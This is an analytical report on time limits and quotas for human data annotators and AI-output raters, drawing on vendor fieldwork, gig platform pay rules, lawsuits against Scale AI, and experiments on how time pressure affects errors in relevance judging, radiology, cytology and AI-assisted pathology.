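For each new type of task, the centre runs a benchmark. Annotators work through part of the dataset for about an hour, a manager averages how many items they finished, and the centre proposes a target or an average handling time (AHT) to the client. Production starts only after the client agrees.

Clients often push for a faster pace. A senior team leader recalled a mapping project in which the benchmark was 50 items an hour and the client expected 60 to 70, which would cut the average time per item from 72 seconds to between 51 and 60. The client's expectation may have had some basis, since it had tried some samples itself. Annotators who run a benchmark also know that their speed will become their target, so they have a reason not to rush, and people get faster with practice.

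A benchmark can make the work look quicker than it is, because it measures about an hour of work, while the target based on it applies all day, possibly for weeks. A senior manager at the vendor's headquarters complained that clients did not acknowledge this. Suppose annotators finish 50 items in the first hour and their comfortable pace then drops by 3% every hour. By the eighth hour they need 89 seconds per item, but the target still allows only 72. At a comfortable pace they would finish about 360 items in the eight-hour day, against a target of 400, and they could close the gap only by hurrying.

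The vendor is in a weak position to resist a client's target because it wants more work from that client. One of the centers began with a team of five for a large corporation in 2012 and had more than 1,500 annotators on that client's projects ten years later. A manager who insists on a slower target may put such growth at risk. Other accounts suggest that this imbalance is common in India. BehanBox's *India's AI boom runs on women's unpaid care and cognitive labour* (2026) describes pressure to lower contract prices and vendors that compete aggressively on labor costs. For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Sambasivan and Prabhat interviewed 25 annotators, ten industry experts and 12 AI practitioners, and concluded that the priorities of people higher up determine the annotators' work.

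### From the agreed average to the hourly count

In almost every project that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues observed, annotators logged their finished items in a tracker every hour. Team leaders made hourly announcements. One told annotators to finish at least 25 items an hour, an average of one every 2 minutes and 24 seconds, and said they could leave for lunch only if they met this target. Annotators on that team therefore had to make up time lost on a hard item within the same hour.

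On a product-matching project with a target of 250 products a day, a junior team leader thought that annotators who had matched only 30 or 40 by midday made more errors in the afternoon because they were behind. If the shift has eight working hours, split evenly around lunch, those annotators would have about 67 seconds for each remaining product to meet the target, instead of the usual 115. This is one manager's impression, and a batch of difficult products could explain both the slow morning and the errors. The centre logged hourly counts and errors for each annotator, so it could have checked the impression against its own records.

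Work for the cashierless shops needed a different measure because customers came in bursts, and an annotator might get six tasks in one hour and 20 in the next. Each day the centre calculated every annotator's average handling time for each type of task, and marked it green or red against the time agreed with the client. In a sample report covering seven days, annotators mostly kept within the agreed time on three tasks that took about a minute. The longest task, checking a bill, had an agreed time of 4.9 minutes, but the daily averages ranged from 5.6 to 7.2. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues altered these figures to protect the client, so the sample illustrates the report's format but isn't evidence of how often teams overran.

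Managers combined speed, accuracy and a "goodwill" score, which covered factors such as flexibility and unplanned leave, into a performance rating from one to four. For accuracy, they counted an error whenever a quality checker changed an annotator's verdict. Annotators could protect their speed and accuracy scores by skipping ambiguous items. When one annotator couldn't tell whether a product was a film or a video game, a colleague recommended skipping it, because a drop in accuracy would mean a meeting and a lecture. As with Google's AETs, skipping filtered out the hardest items.

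### Six seconds for a box

Developers train vision systems, such as those in self-driving cars, on images in which annotators have drawn boxes around objects. A senior annotation manager told Chandhiramowuli that the industry standard was six seconds per box, which is 600 boxes an hour if there are no pauses. This manager is the only source for the claim that six seconds is an industry standard.

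Six seconds, the time allowed for a box, would be too short for judging text, since a person reads only about 24 words in that time. An annotator drawing a box usually sees the object at a glance and spends the rest of the time placing the corners. A rater has to read an answer before starting to judge it, and may then have to look something up. The six seconds also apply to each box rather than to the whole image, so a street scene with 20 cars and pedestrians would get two minutes. Mistakes are also easier to spot in boxes than in answers, because a reviewer can see that an edge is off but can't tell a wrong date from a right one just by looking at it.

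Some visual work is slow for the same reasons as judging text. To check a shopper's bill, annotators had to watch the video and work out whether someone was picking up an apple or putting it back. The time needed depends mostly on how much evidence a worker has to take in before deciding, and drawing a box requires very little. The six-second target shows how finely clients and vendors measure the work, but it is no evidence of how much pressure text raters are under.

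### The disputed quota at Sama

The best-documented quota for text comes from Kenya. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four employees of Sama, an outsourcing company. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of text snippets, many of which described sexual abuse, hate speech or violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a toxic-text detector that it built into ChatGPT.

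Three employees said that Sama expected them to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. OpenAI said it had not issued any productivity targets. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000, but Perrigo gives no average, so the last column of the table assumes a 500-word passage read at 240 words a minute.

| Passages per shift | According to | Time per passage | With an hour of breaks | Left after reading 500 words |
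|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Sama | 7.7 min | 6.9 min | 5 min 38 s |
| 150 | Workers, low end | 3.6 min | 3.2 min | 1 min 31 s |
| 250 | Workers, high end | 2.2 min | 1.9 min | 5 s |

The last column is based on nine full hours of work. If workers took an hour of breaks, those at the top of the range couldn't finish reading a 500-word passage in the average time. A 1,000-word passage takes more than four minutes to read, which is longer than either of the workers' averages but well within Sama's. How much the workers had to skim depends heavily on the average passage length, and also on whether the workers' or Sama's figures are right.

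The size of the job weakly suggests that the lower rate, 70 snippets per shift, is closer to the truth. Around three dozen people worked on it, and even 100,000 snippets would take 36 people only 11 shifts at 250 each, compared with 40 shifts at 70. Sama canceled the work in February 2022, about three months after it started. However, several people may have labeled each snippet, the teams may have started small, and "tens of thousands" is a loose figure. The workers may also have been describing a target that few of them reached.

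Labeling toxic text is probably quicker than checking facts, because annotators can often recognize an explicit passage within a sentence or two. But the label sometimes depended on the whole text. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to classify a story that began with a clear sexual assault and later became ambiguous about consent, which someone who read only the opening would have missed.

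Junior workers could also earn commission for meeting targets such as accuracy and speed. Exceeding all of them could raise take-home pay by about 9%, from at least $1.32 an hour to as much as $1.44. Sama gave a higher range for its workers' pay, from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour.

### When the timer runs out

On gig platforms, workers take tasks from home, with a timer in place of a team leader. Platforms have different rules for what happens when time runs out, and some publish them.

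Handshake, a career platform that also recruits people to train AI, caps the paid time for each task at a level that reflects the average for similar tasks. Workers who reach the cap must still submit the task and make any revisions reviewers request, but they aren't paid for the extra time. If task times vary as much as assumed earlier for untimed judgments, 38% of tasks would run past the average, and about 24% of all working time would be unpaid. Hourly workers could not make up the loss by finishing other tasks early, because they would be paid only for the time those tasks took. The unpaid share could be lower if Handshake's task times vary less.

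The annotation platform Kaya Tasks has a harsher rule. According to its help page, *What is an expired task?*, an expired task goes to another annotator, and the first annotator loses their work and isn't paid for it. The platform says this is partly to stop people from hoarding tasks.

Outlier, owned by the data company Scale AI, seems to use a mixture of these rules. AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 workers at Outlier and its competitors. When the time for a task ran out, Outlier workers could abandon it or continue at a reduced rate. Two workers on different continents confirmed that they got nothing if they also used up the overtime, though this did not happen on every project. An American teacher with a PhD described spending two hours reworking a document. The system flagged two problems, and the teacher fixed one but couldn't find the other before time ran out, leaving no prospect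 of pay. This is one person's account, but it resembles the one-hour expiry that a former Outlier worker described to AWU-CWA and TechEquity.

These rules should affect the work differently. If a task expires without pay, a worker with five minutes left has a strong reason to submit the work as it stands, and tasks that take too long never reach the client. Under Handshake's rule, the client still gets the hard items, but the worker finishes them unpaid. Both rules put the most pressure on the end of a task, when a worker who has finished writing might otherwise check the result.

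Participants in research studies can lose their pay in the same way. Prolific, where many academics recruit, shows participants an intended completion time and a maximum (*Why does my submission show as timed out?*). Researchers typically don't pay for a submission that exceeds the maximum. The maximum applies to the whole study, so a participant can spend longer on one item and make up the time on the next.

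Platforms can also create time pressure without a timer. Alignerr, another source of AI training work, pays a fixed sum per task on some projects and, on others, pays only for tasks that reviewers accept. Making pay depend on acceptance discourages careless work, but it doesn't necessarily make it worth slowing down. For example, if a task pays $20 and reviewers accept 80% of those done in 30 minutes and 95% of those done in 45, the faster worker can expect $32 an hour and the slower one about $25. On its per-task projects, Alignerr pays reviewers by the hour, so they have less reason to rush than the workers they check.

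### What the lawsuits establish

In December 2024 Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, filed a class action against Scale AI in San Francisco. The complaint alleged that an algorithm reduced or denied pay when projects exceeded their time limits (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*, 2025). It also alleged that Scale allowed too little time for safety work such as drafting responses to questions about self-harm and violence (Bloomberg Law, *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says*, 2024).

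Scale agreed to settle for $12.5 million and denied liability. The court has given preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an account of the case by the law firm King & Siegel. The fund covers people who worked for Scale in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The main claim was that Scale had wrongly classified its workers as independent contractors, so the payment does not show that the allegations about timers were true, and no trial tested them. The Department of Labor dropped its inquiry into Scale in May 2025, Gazetteer SF reported, so a federal investigation won't resolve them either.

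Handshake and Kaya Tasks certainly don't pay for time over a task's limit, since both publish this rule. Outlier very likely does the same on some projects, because workers in several countries independently describe much the same practice as the complaint. None of these sources shows how many minutes a typical task allows or how often workers run out of time.

### Tasks that take hours

Some production work is much slower. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026; roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows Katya (a pseudonym), a contractor at Mercor, which sells training data. On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each question, and then a detailed list of criteria for what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. The project stopped after two days.

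AI companies pay for such criteria because most professional work can't be tested automatically. A computer can check whether a program runs, but it can't judge the quality of a financial analysis. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and pay on such platforms can reach $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). So the long tasks are not rare, though nobody has published their share of the work.

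Writing criteria is a different job from judging an output, so the hours it takes are not directly comparable with a rater's minutes. A developer can use one set of criteria to score many outputs. If the set took four hours to write and the developer scores 1,000 outputs with it, that is about 14 seconds of human time per output. An oversight in the criteria would affect all of those scores, but the writer has hours to find it, and a second person looks for it afterwards. The experts who spent more than an hour grading each of GDPval's professional tasks are a better comparison because they judged outputs, but they did so for an OpenAI evaluation, not as routine work on a gig platform.

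Even a long time limit can be too short. The teacher at Outlier lost out after two hours of work, and a language specialist there told AlgorithmWatch that most tasks with a one-hour limit were too hard to finish in that time. Katya's second project at Mercor involved rating real conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well it followed instructions. The training session started 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening, and she worked until she had to sleep. She did so because she was afraid the work would disappear again, not because of a timer, so a longer time limit would not have helped.

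### What the clock leaves out

Logged time often omits preparation. According to Outlier's *Frequently asked questions*, people start earning only when they reach tasks, after 30 to 90 minutes of general onboarding and a further stage of guidelines and assessment for each project. The British trainer whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training over three months, or 20 minutes of training for every paid hour. AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South who spent 22.7 hours a week on their platform, of which 7.8 were unpaid. Clarkson Law Firm represents plaintiffs who have sued both Scale and its competitor Surge AI over unpaid training time, among other things.

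Unpaid preparation greatly lowers a worker's real hourly wage, but it doesn't add to the time spent checking any one answer. If someone reads instructions for an hour and then judges 20 items at three minutes each, including that hour would double the apparent time per item to six minutes and make the checking look more thorough than it was. Leaving the hour out could make the checking look less thorough than it was if the instructions are so long that people keep returning to them in the middle of an item.

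Workers can also check an answer while the timer is paused. Outlier's and Handshake's timers both have a pause button meant for breaks, and a worker close to the cap could pause and keep reading. Handshake also lets workers correct the recorded time before they submit. Nobody seems to have measured how often people work off the clock, but this unrecorded work makes the cap look sufficient and may keep the next cap too short, as with AETs based on recent times.

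Other errors make the logged time too long. Handshake's timer keeps running after the worker closes the browser tab. Workers on hourly pay who finish early also have a reason to let the clock run up to the cap. Many records just under the cap could therefore mean either that the cap is limiting how long workers spend on the task or that workers are running the clock to collect the full pay.

Closer surveillance solves only part of this. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency GIZ, describes systems in Asia and Africa that track data workers' keystrokes, errors and productivity in real time. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in October over Outlier's tracking of European workers. Scale says it discloses the tracking and workers agree to it. A keystroke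 log records pauses in typing, but it can't distinguish a worker who has left the desk from one who is carefully reading a long passage.

The Indian centers' records did not fully capture teamwork. When a family with three children left one of the cashierless shops, three or four annotators checked the bill together, each following one child through the video. The center's system credits every verdict to a single annotator. If four people each spent five minutes on that bill, the task took 20 minutes of annotators' time, but an AHT based on the verdict alone would be five minutes.

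## Experiments that varied checking time in search judging and medical image reading

Annotation vendors record how long their workers take, but those records can't show how more or less time would change the errors, as an experiment can. Some of the most useful experiments come from outside AI. Search engine researchers have given people judging documents time limits of a few seconds to a minute, and radiologists have read scans at twice their usual speed. In some of these experiments time made no clear difference, but in one, working faster nearly tripled the serious mistakes.

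### Search judgments in 15 or 30 seconds

Developers test search engines on documents that people have labeled for relevance to a topic. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) ran four experiments on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower to find out how little time such a label needs. They concluded that a time limit improved the labels, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per document. The full results, in Maddalena's thesis *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, support a weaker conclusion.

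In the first experiment, workers in the United States and India judged 40 news documents with no time limit, on a four-step scale from not relevant to highly relevant. The median judgment took 13 seconds in both countries. The quickest quarter took less than about seven seconds, and the slowest took around ten minutes. The team compared the majority verdict of five workers on each document with labels from an earlier project, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

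| Experiment | Time to view the document | Kappa, US | Kappa, India |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Second | At most 30 s | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Second | At most 15 s | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Second | At most 7 s | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Second | At most 3 s | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Third | At most 30 s | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Third | At most 15 s | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Fourth | Exactly 6 s | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Fourth | Exactly 30 s | 0.61 | 0.50 |
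| Fourth | Exactly 50 s | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The second experiment used different documents, and every worker judged the 30-second ones first, while still learning the task, so its results can't be compared with the untimed result. They do show that this work needs little time, since workers did only slightly worse when they saw a document for three seconds than when they saw one for 30. However, with the three-second limit they usually answered after the document had disappeared, so they had some extra time to think.

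The third experiment is the clearest test because it used the same documents as the untimed one. With a 15-second limit, agreement barely changed, falling from 0.50 to 0.49 among American workers and rising from 0.47 to 0.50 among Indian workers. Maddalena also reports that agreement with a second, simpler set of labels improved from 0.28 and 0.24 without a limit to 0.38 and 0.35 with the 15-second limit. But those untimed figures are close to the averages for single workers, and the majority verdicts of untimed workers scored 0.34 and 0.36. If the timed figures are majority verdicts, most of the improvement disappears.

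In the fourth experiment, workers had to look at each document for a fixed time and couldn't move on early. The team tested ten durations from 6 to 50 seconds and kept the total viewing time per document at 150 seconds, so 25 people judged each document at 6 seconds and five people at 30. The highest agreement for American workers, 0.61 at 30 seconds, is the main support for the claim that limits improve quality. Maddalena reports that this peak is statistically significant, but it is the highest of ten results that vary considerably, with 0.60 at 21.5 seconds and 0.54 at 25. Averaged over all ten durations, agreement was 0.53 in the US and 0.43 in India, so American workers did slightly better than without a limit and Indian workers slightly worse.

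A limit could still improve quality in some cases. Maddalena suggests that too much time allows distractions and attracts lazy workers, and a countdown may keep people looking at the page. The fixed display also sets a minimum time as well as a maximum, and 30 seconds is more than twice the median time that workers chose for themselves. Some of the benefit attributed to limiting the time may therefore come from making hasty workers spend longer.

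Agreement was lowest on the two most technical topics, ultraviolet damage to the eyes and carbon monoxide poisoning. Maddalena took this as a sign that time limits may suit general topics better.

### A stable accuracy that hid more false positives

Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, ran a similar test in a laboratory, where participants could not switch to another browser tab. Forty-eight people, nearly all students, each judged 120 newspaper articles on six topics. Half the articles were relevant. The time limit was 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and for half the judgments participants saw a paragraph from the article instead of the whole text.

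| Limit | Average time used | Accuracy | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 9.0 s | 70% | 68% | 30% |
| 30 s | 12.3 s | 70% | 64% | 26% |
| 60 s | 17.0 s | 72% | 64% | 23% |

Accuracy changed little with the time limit, and the difference was not statistically significant. But participants accepted 30% of the irrelevant articles at 15 seconds and 23% at 60, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They also accepted slightly more of the relevant articles at 15 seconds, which kept overall accuracy steady. If only one article in ten had been relevant, the same acceptance rates would have given an accuracy of 70% at 15 seconds and 76% at 60.

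With less time, participants seem to have become readier to say yes and perhaps also slightly worse at telling relevant articles from irrelevant ones. Sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.29 at 60 seconds to 1.12 at 15, though that drop could be due to chance. The cut-off for acceptance (c) fell from about 0.20 to 0.03. Rahbariasl reports the opposite shift, with people readier to accept when they had more time, because the thesis leaves the minus sign out of the formula for c. The acceptance rates in the table confirm that they accepted more readily with less time.

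On full articles, the 60-second limit ran out in only 4% of judgments, compared with 21% for the 15-second limit. Even at 15 seconds, most people finished early because they could see the countdown and sped up.

*Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019) tested the same three limits with 60 participants and also found no significant loss of quality at 15 seconds. The paper probably includes the thesis data, since the designs are so similar, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

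Showing a paragraph instead of the full article also saved time without lowering accuracy. Participants took 10.6 seconds on a paragraph and were right 72% of the time, compared with 14.9 seconds and 70% on a full article. A program had selected the paragraph that looked most relevant, so participants didn't have to search for it. However, the program was trained on the gold labels and would probably select less well on a topic that nobody had labeled.

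### Radiologists at double speed

Reading a scan resembles looking for an error more than judging relevance does, because the radiologist has to find something that may not be there. In a 2015 pilot study, Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five experienced radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. They first established each radiologist's usual reporting time. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at that speed and 12 others of similar difficulty in half the time.

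At normal speed, the five readers made six major misses in 60 scans (10%). At double speed, they made 16 in 60 (27%), and four of the five did worse. The difference is statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 3 to 30 percentage points. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the 60 scans at each speed as independent, although only five people read them.

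The result is about what a very simple model of searching would predict. If a reader's attention falls on parts of the scan at random, the chance of missing an abnormality after time t is

P(miss) = exp(−kt),

where k depends on how fast the reader searches and how easy the abnormality is to see. Halving the time turns the miss rate into its own square root. If every scan contained one important finding, a miss rate of 10% would become 32%. If only half of them did, readers would have missed 20% of the findings at normal speed and 45% at double speed, which works out at 22% of scans. The observed 27% lies between the two. Real radiologists don't search at random, and a result this uncertain would fit many other models too, but the arithmetic shows that a large effect from halving the time is not surprising.

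The study set the limit at half of each reader's own time, which put pressure on all five. A common cap would have left the fastest readers unaffected.

An older experiment shows the opposite pattern. Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988), in *Lung lesions*, showed four observers chest X-rays from 40 patients with obvious cancers, 40 with subtle ones and 40 healthy people. The observers saw the films for a quarter of a second, one second, four seconds or as long as they liked. They noticed the obvious cancers almost every time, even in a quarter of a second. Overall, they missed more cancers with one second or less, but did about as well in four seconds as with unlimited time. They missed some of the subtle cancers even with unlimited time. Observers can see a whole film at once, while an average CT examination in 2010 contained 679 images.

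### Reading speed and errors in hospital records

Larger studies of radiologists mostly compare records, and their results conflict. Hanna and colleagues examined almost 3 million cases from a company that reads scans remotely. Shifts with at least one error averaged 13 examinations an hour and shifts without errors averaged 11, but the rates varied so much within each group that the two groups overlapped heavily.

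Ivanovic and colleagues compared brain and spine examinations that had led to diagnostic errors with others that had not. According to Medical Xpress (2023), errors were more likely on busy shifts (odds ratio 1.27) and when the radiologist had spent longer on the examination (odds ratio 1.18). The second result is probably because difficult examinations take longer and lead to more errors. Shift workload depends much less on the difficulty of any one scan, so it is a better indicator of time pressure, although busy shifts are also tiring.

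Radiologists at a London hospital spent about the same time on scans with and without discrepancies. *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, an AuntMinnieEurope article, gives averages of 25.8 and 25.0 minutes for CT scans and 1.2 and 1.0 minutes for X-rays. But the comparison included only 27 CT examinations, and their times varied widely. If there were 27 in each group, a difference of less than about nine minutes would not have been statistically significant.

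Muroff and Berlin reviewed this literature in 2019 and found no credible link between a radiologist's speed and accuracy. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, they objected that many of the studies rest on a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans. That criticism also applies to Sokolovskaya's pilot. But much of the debate is about whether fast radiologists are worse than slow ones. The pilot, though small, provides better evidence than the records on whether the same radiologist gets worse when hurried.

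Extra time can also add errors. Christensen and colleagues found that the abnormalities trainee radiologists reported toward the end of a search were more often false alarms than real. Raters of AI outputs might likewise start to reject correct answers if they had to keep looking, and a study that published only the share of wrong answers accepted would not show this.

### The legal ceiling on cervical smears

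People who screen cervical smears for cancer look through a microscope for a few abnormal cells among many normal ones. US federal rules allow one person to screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, and someone who screens for only four hours may examine at most 50. In a public comment on the rules, ASCT (2012), a professional society for these screeners, quoted the provision that 100 slides is an absolute maximum and must not serve as a performance target. The supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener based on their performance and reassess it at least every six months.

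This is the reverse of an annotation quota, because it sets a minimum average time per item instead of a maximum.

| Rule | Most slides in an eight-hour day | Average time per slide |
|---|---|---|
| Federal limit | 100 | 4.8 min |
| New York proposal, 2026 | 80 | 6 min |
| ThinPrep imaging system | 200 | 2.4 min |
| FocalPoint imaging system | 170 | 2.8 min |

The times assume eight hours at the microscope without a break. The New York figure comes from a revised standard that the state's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), proposed in August. The last two rows are for machines that assist the screener. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that the Food and Drug Administration set these higher limits when it approved the devices. ASCT pointed out that the 100-slide rule predates automated screening. A tool that does some of the searching can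 reduce the time a person needs, as with Rahbariasl's paragraphs.

These limits are not evidence of how many abnormal slides people miss at a given pace, so the ceiling is better treated as a regulator's judgment of a safe pace than as a measured point on the speed-accuracy curve. Measuring the miss rate would take a lot of work. Suppose that 5% of slides are abnormal, and that a screener misses 10% of those at a comfortable pace and 15% at 100 slides a day. A study would need about 680 abnormal slides at each pace to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The faster pace alone would take 136 days of screening, and somebody would have to re-examine the slides that passed as normal to find the misses. A laboratory could do it much faster by mixing known abnormal slides into the queue.

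### Hurried pathologists and advice from an AI

People who are short of time may also rely more on advice. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) with 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff. Participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of stained tissue, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

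The AI was a real detection program that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on others. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a common genetic test. The team then counted how often people who had been correct without the AI switched to the wrong side of the threshold after seeing wrong advice.

This happened in 19 of 280 estimates without the countdown and in 19 of 280 with it. With so few cases, time pressure could have raised the rate from about 7% to 11% without the study detecting it. The 7% is a share of all estimates made with the AI's help, including many where this mistake was impossible because the AI was right or the person had been wrong to begin with. The rate was therefore higher among the estimates where the mistake was possible.

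Time pressure increased the weight participants gave to the AI's advice. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), they averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant rise. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same experiment and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer more under time pressure, although participants' own earlier estimates still had slightly more influence. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

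Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that time pressure made the mistakes more severe. When wrong advice overturned a correct estimate, the final answer was off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. But each condition had only 19 such cases, and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants were mostly right to rely on the AI in this experiment. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 points, so hurried people with the AI did better than unhurried people without it. The experiment therefore offers good evidence that hurried experts give advice more weight, which makes their accuracy depend more on whether the advice is right, but no evidence that they accept wrong advice more often.

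Earlier experiments conflict on whether time pressure makes people depend more on an automated aid. Rosbach and colleagues cite one from 2008 in which dependence increased and another from 2022 in which it fell. People with very little time may skip the advice if reading it takes effort. The countdown may also poorly imitate hospital work, where, as the team acknowledges, the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting and not from a clock on each one.

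### Why the time mattered in some experiments and not in others

| Task | Change in time | Did the limit bind? | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of news documents (Maddalena) | No limit to 15 s | For a large minority, since the untimed median was 13 s | None clear |
| Relevance of newspaper articles (Rahbariasl) | 60 s to 15 s | At 15 s for some, at 60 s for almost nobody | Irrelevant articles accepted rose from 23% to 30% |
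| Cancers on chest X-rays (Oestmann and colleagues) | Unlimited to 4 s, then to 1 s or less | Probably for most, at the shortest times | Little at 4 s, more misses at 1 s or less |
| Major findings on CT scans (Sokolovskaya and colleagues) | Half of each reader's usual time | For everyone | Major misses rose from 10% to 27% of scans |
| Tumor cells, with AI advice (Rosbach and colleagues) | No countdown to 10 s | Not reported | Wrong advice accepted equally often but advice given more weight |

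Time limits did the most harm when readers had to search through a lot of material and would have used more time than the limit allowed. A headline and a few sentences usually show whether a news article is about railway accidents, and an obvious tumor stands out on a single film. In such tasks accuracy levels off within seconds, so a limit longer than that has little effect on it. But an abnormality in a CT scan may appear in only a few of several hundred images, and a reader who skips those images can't find it.

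Comparing time limits can also mislead if none of them leaves enough time for the search. This may be why results were similar at 60, 90 and 120 seconds in the debate pilot, since none of these limits gave judges enough time to read the story.

Expert radiologists find abnormalities sooner than trainees and with fewer eye movements, partly because they have seen so many normal scans that they readily notice anything unusual. Raters of AI answers seem unlikely to develop the same ability. Healthy lungs look much alike across patients, but correct answers about tax law have little in common with correct answers about chemistry, and a fluent wrong sentence looks like the sentences around it.

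Parts of a rater's job resemble judging relevance. A rater can tell within seconds that an answer is off topic, rude or in the wrong format, so a short time limit should do little harm to those judgments. Finding the one false claim in a long answer is much more like reading a CT scan, because the rater has to check the whole answer and most of it is fine. It may be even harder, because a radiologist can at least see a lesion by looking straight at it for long enough, while a rater usually has to look outside the answer for proof that a date is wrong.

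The AI answer is also advice about what to believe, like the tumor estimate. The pathologists had already formed their own opinion, and they crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 estimates. A rater who reads an answer to an unfamiliar question has no earlier opinion to compare it with, so a time limit might increase acceptance of wrong answers more than it did in that experiment.

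The random-search formula gives a rough estimate of how many more faults raters would miss with less time. Bulian and colleagues' climate raters missed about 41% of the planted faults at their own pace. If every miss was due to an incomplete search, halving their time would raise that to 64%. Some of the misses must have come from a lack of knowledge, which more time would not fix. But even if half of them did, the raters would still miss about 61% in half the time.

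## Laboratory limits and production targets on one scale

A fair comparison of time limits has to account for the amount of text, because three minutes is plenty for a search result but very little for a short story. The fourth column of the table gives the reading speed a rater would need to get through everything once, with no time left for checking or writing.

| Case | Minutes per item | Words to read | Words per minute needed | Outside lookup | If time runs out |
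|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, speed test | 0.75 | 3,900 | 5,200 | Not mentioned | A blank answer counts as wrong |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn debate | 1.5 | 4,700 | 3,100 | Not mentioned | 30 seconds to answer, then automatic submission |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn debate | 5 | 4,700 | 940 | Not mentioned | Not stated |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | 3 | 3,750 | 1,250 | Not mentioned | Not stated |
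| Wen and colleagues, programs | 10 | Unknown | Unknown | Raters could run tests but not copy the code | Not stated |
| Google, Bard audits | As little as 3 | Unknown | Unknown | Quick web search | Automatic flags, according to a rater; Google disputes this |
| GlobalLogic, two responses | 15, earlier 30 | 1,000 | 67, earlier 33 | Yes | Unknown |
| GlobalLogic, fact-checking | 5 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Managers monitor handling times |
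| Sama, according to workers | 2.2 to 3.6 | 500 (assumed) | 140 to 230 | Unknown | Worker falls behind the shift quota |
| Sama, according to the company | 7.7 | 500 (assumed) | 65 | Unknown | Worker falls behind the shift quota |
| Outlier, some projects | 60 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Task expires without pay |

Wen and colleagues give an average passage length of about 5,000 tokens. Pang and colleagues equate 2,000 to 8,000 tokens with 1,500 to 6,000 words, so 5,000 tokens is about 3,750 words. The texts in the debate studies were longer.

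The unknown lengths matter most for the Bard audits. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes one task in which raters received a user's question, the chatbot's response, and a few AI-generated sentences with their sources. A rater could read everything in a minute or two if the sources were single paragraphs, but if they were whole web pages, three minutes might be as tight a limit as it was for a QuALITY passage.

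### Reading speed

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. Most people read between 175 and 300 words a minute for non-fiction and between 200 and 320 for fiction. Textbooks often give a figure of 300, which is too high for an average.

Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes, but a 3,750-word passage takes about 16 minutes to read at 238 words a minute and almost 12 at 320. The raters also had to read the question, the two options and the model's argument, which total about 200 words in the paper's example. At 238 words a minute, reading those takes 50 seconds and leaves time for about 500 words of the passage, or a seventh of it. The form also had a box for the rater's reason, and typing one would take up more of the three minutes.

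Two 500-word GlobalLogic responses take a little over four minutes to read, which leaves almost 11 minutes on a 15-minute timer or about 48 seconds on a five-minute one. The length of the responses in the five-minute work is unknown, so the 48-second figure applies only if they were also 500 words each.

These times are probably too short for raters, because people read more slowly when they are looking for a mistake. Brysbaert describes several old reading tests in which students had to mark a word that spoiled the sense of a short paragraph. They read easy, primary-school texts at about 309 words a minute, and college-level texts at 212 on one test and between 130 and 154 on another. The tests also differed in length and layout, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. The psychologist Miles Tinker, who used the easy version, objected that the wrong words in the harder tests were too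 difficult to notice in normal reading. That is a fair objection to a test of reading speed, but raters also have to find mistakes that are hard to notice. At 150 words a minute, reading two 500-word responses would take almost seven minutes, longer than the five-minute timer.

People also read more slowly in a second language. Wen and colleagues hired only native English speakers for the reading task, but many commercial raters who judge English text probably speak it as a second language.

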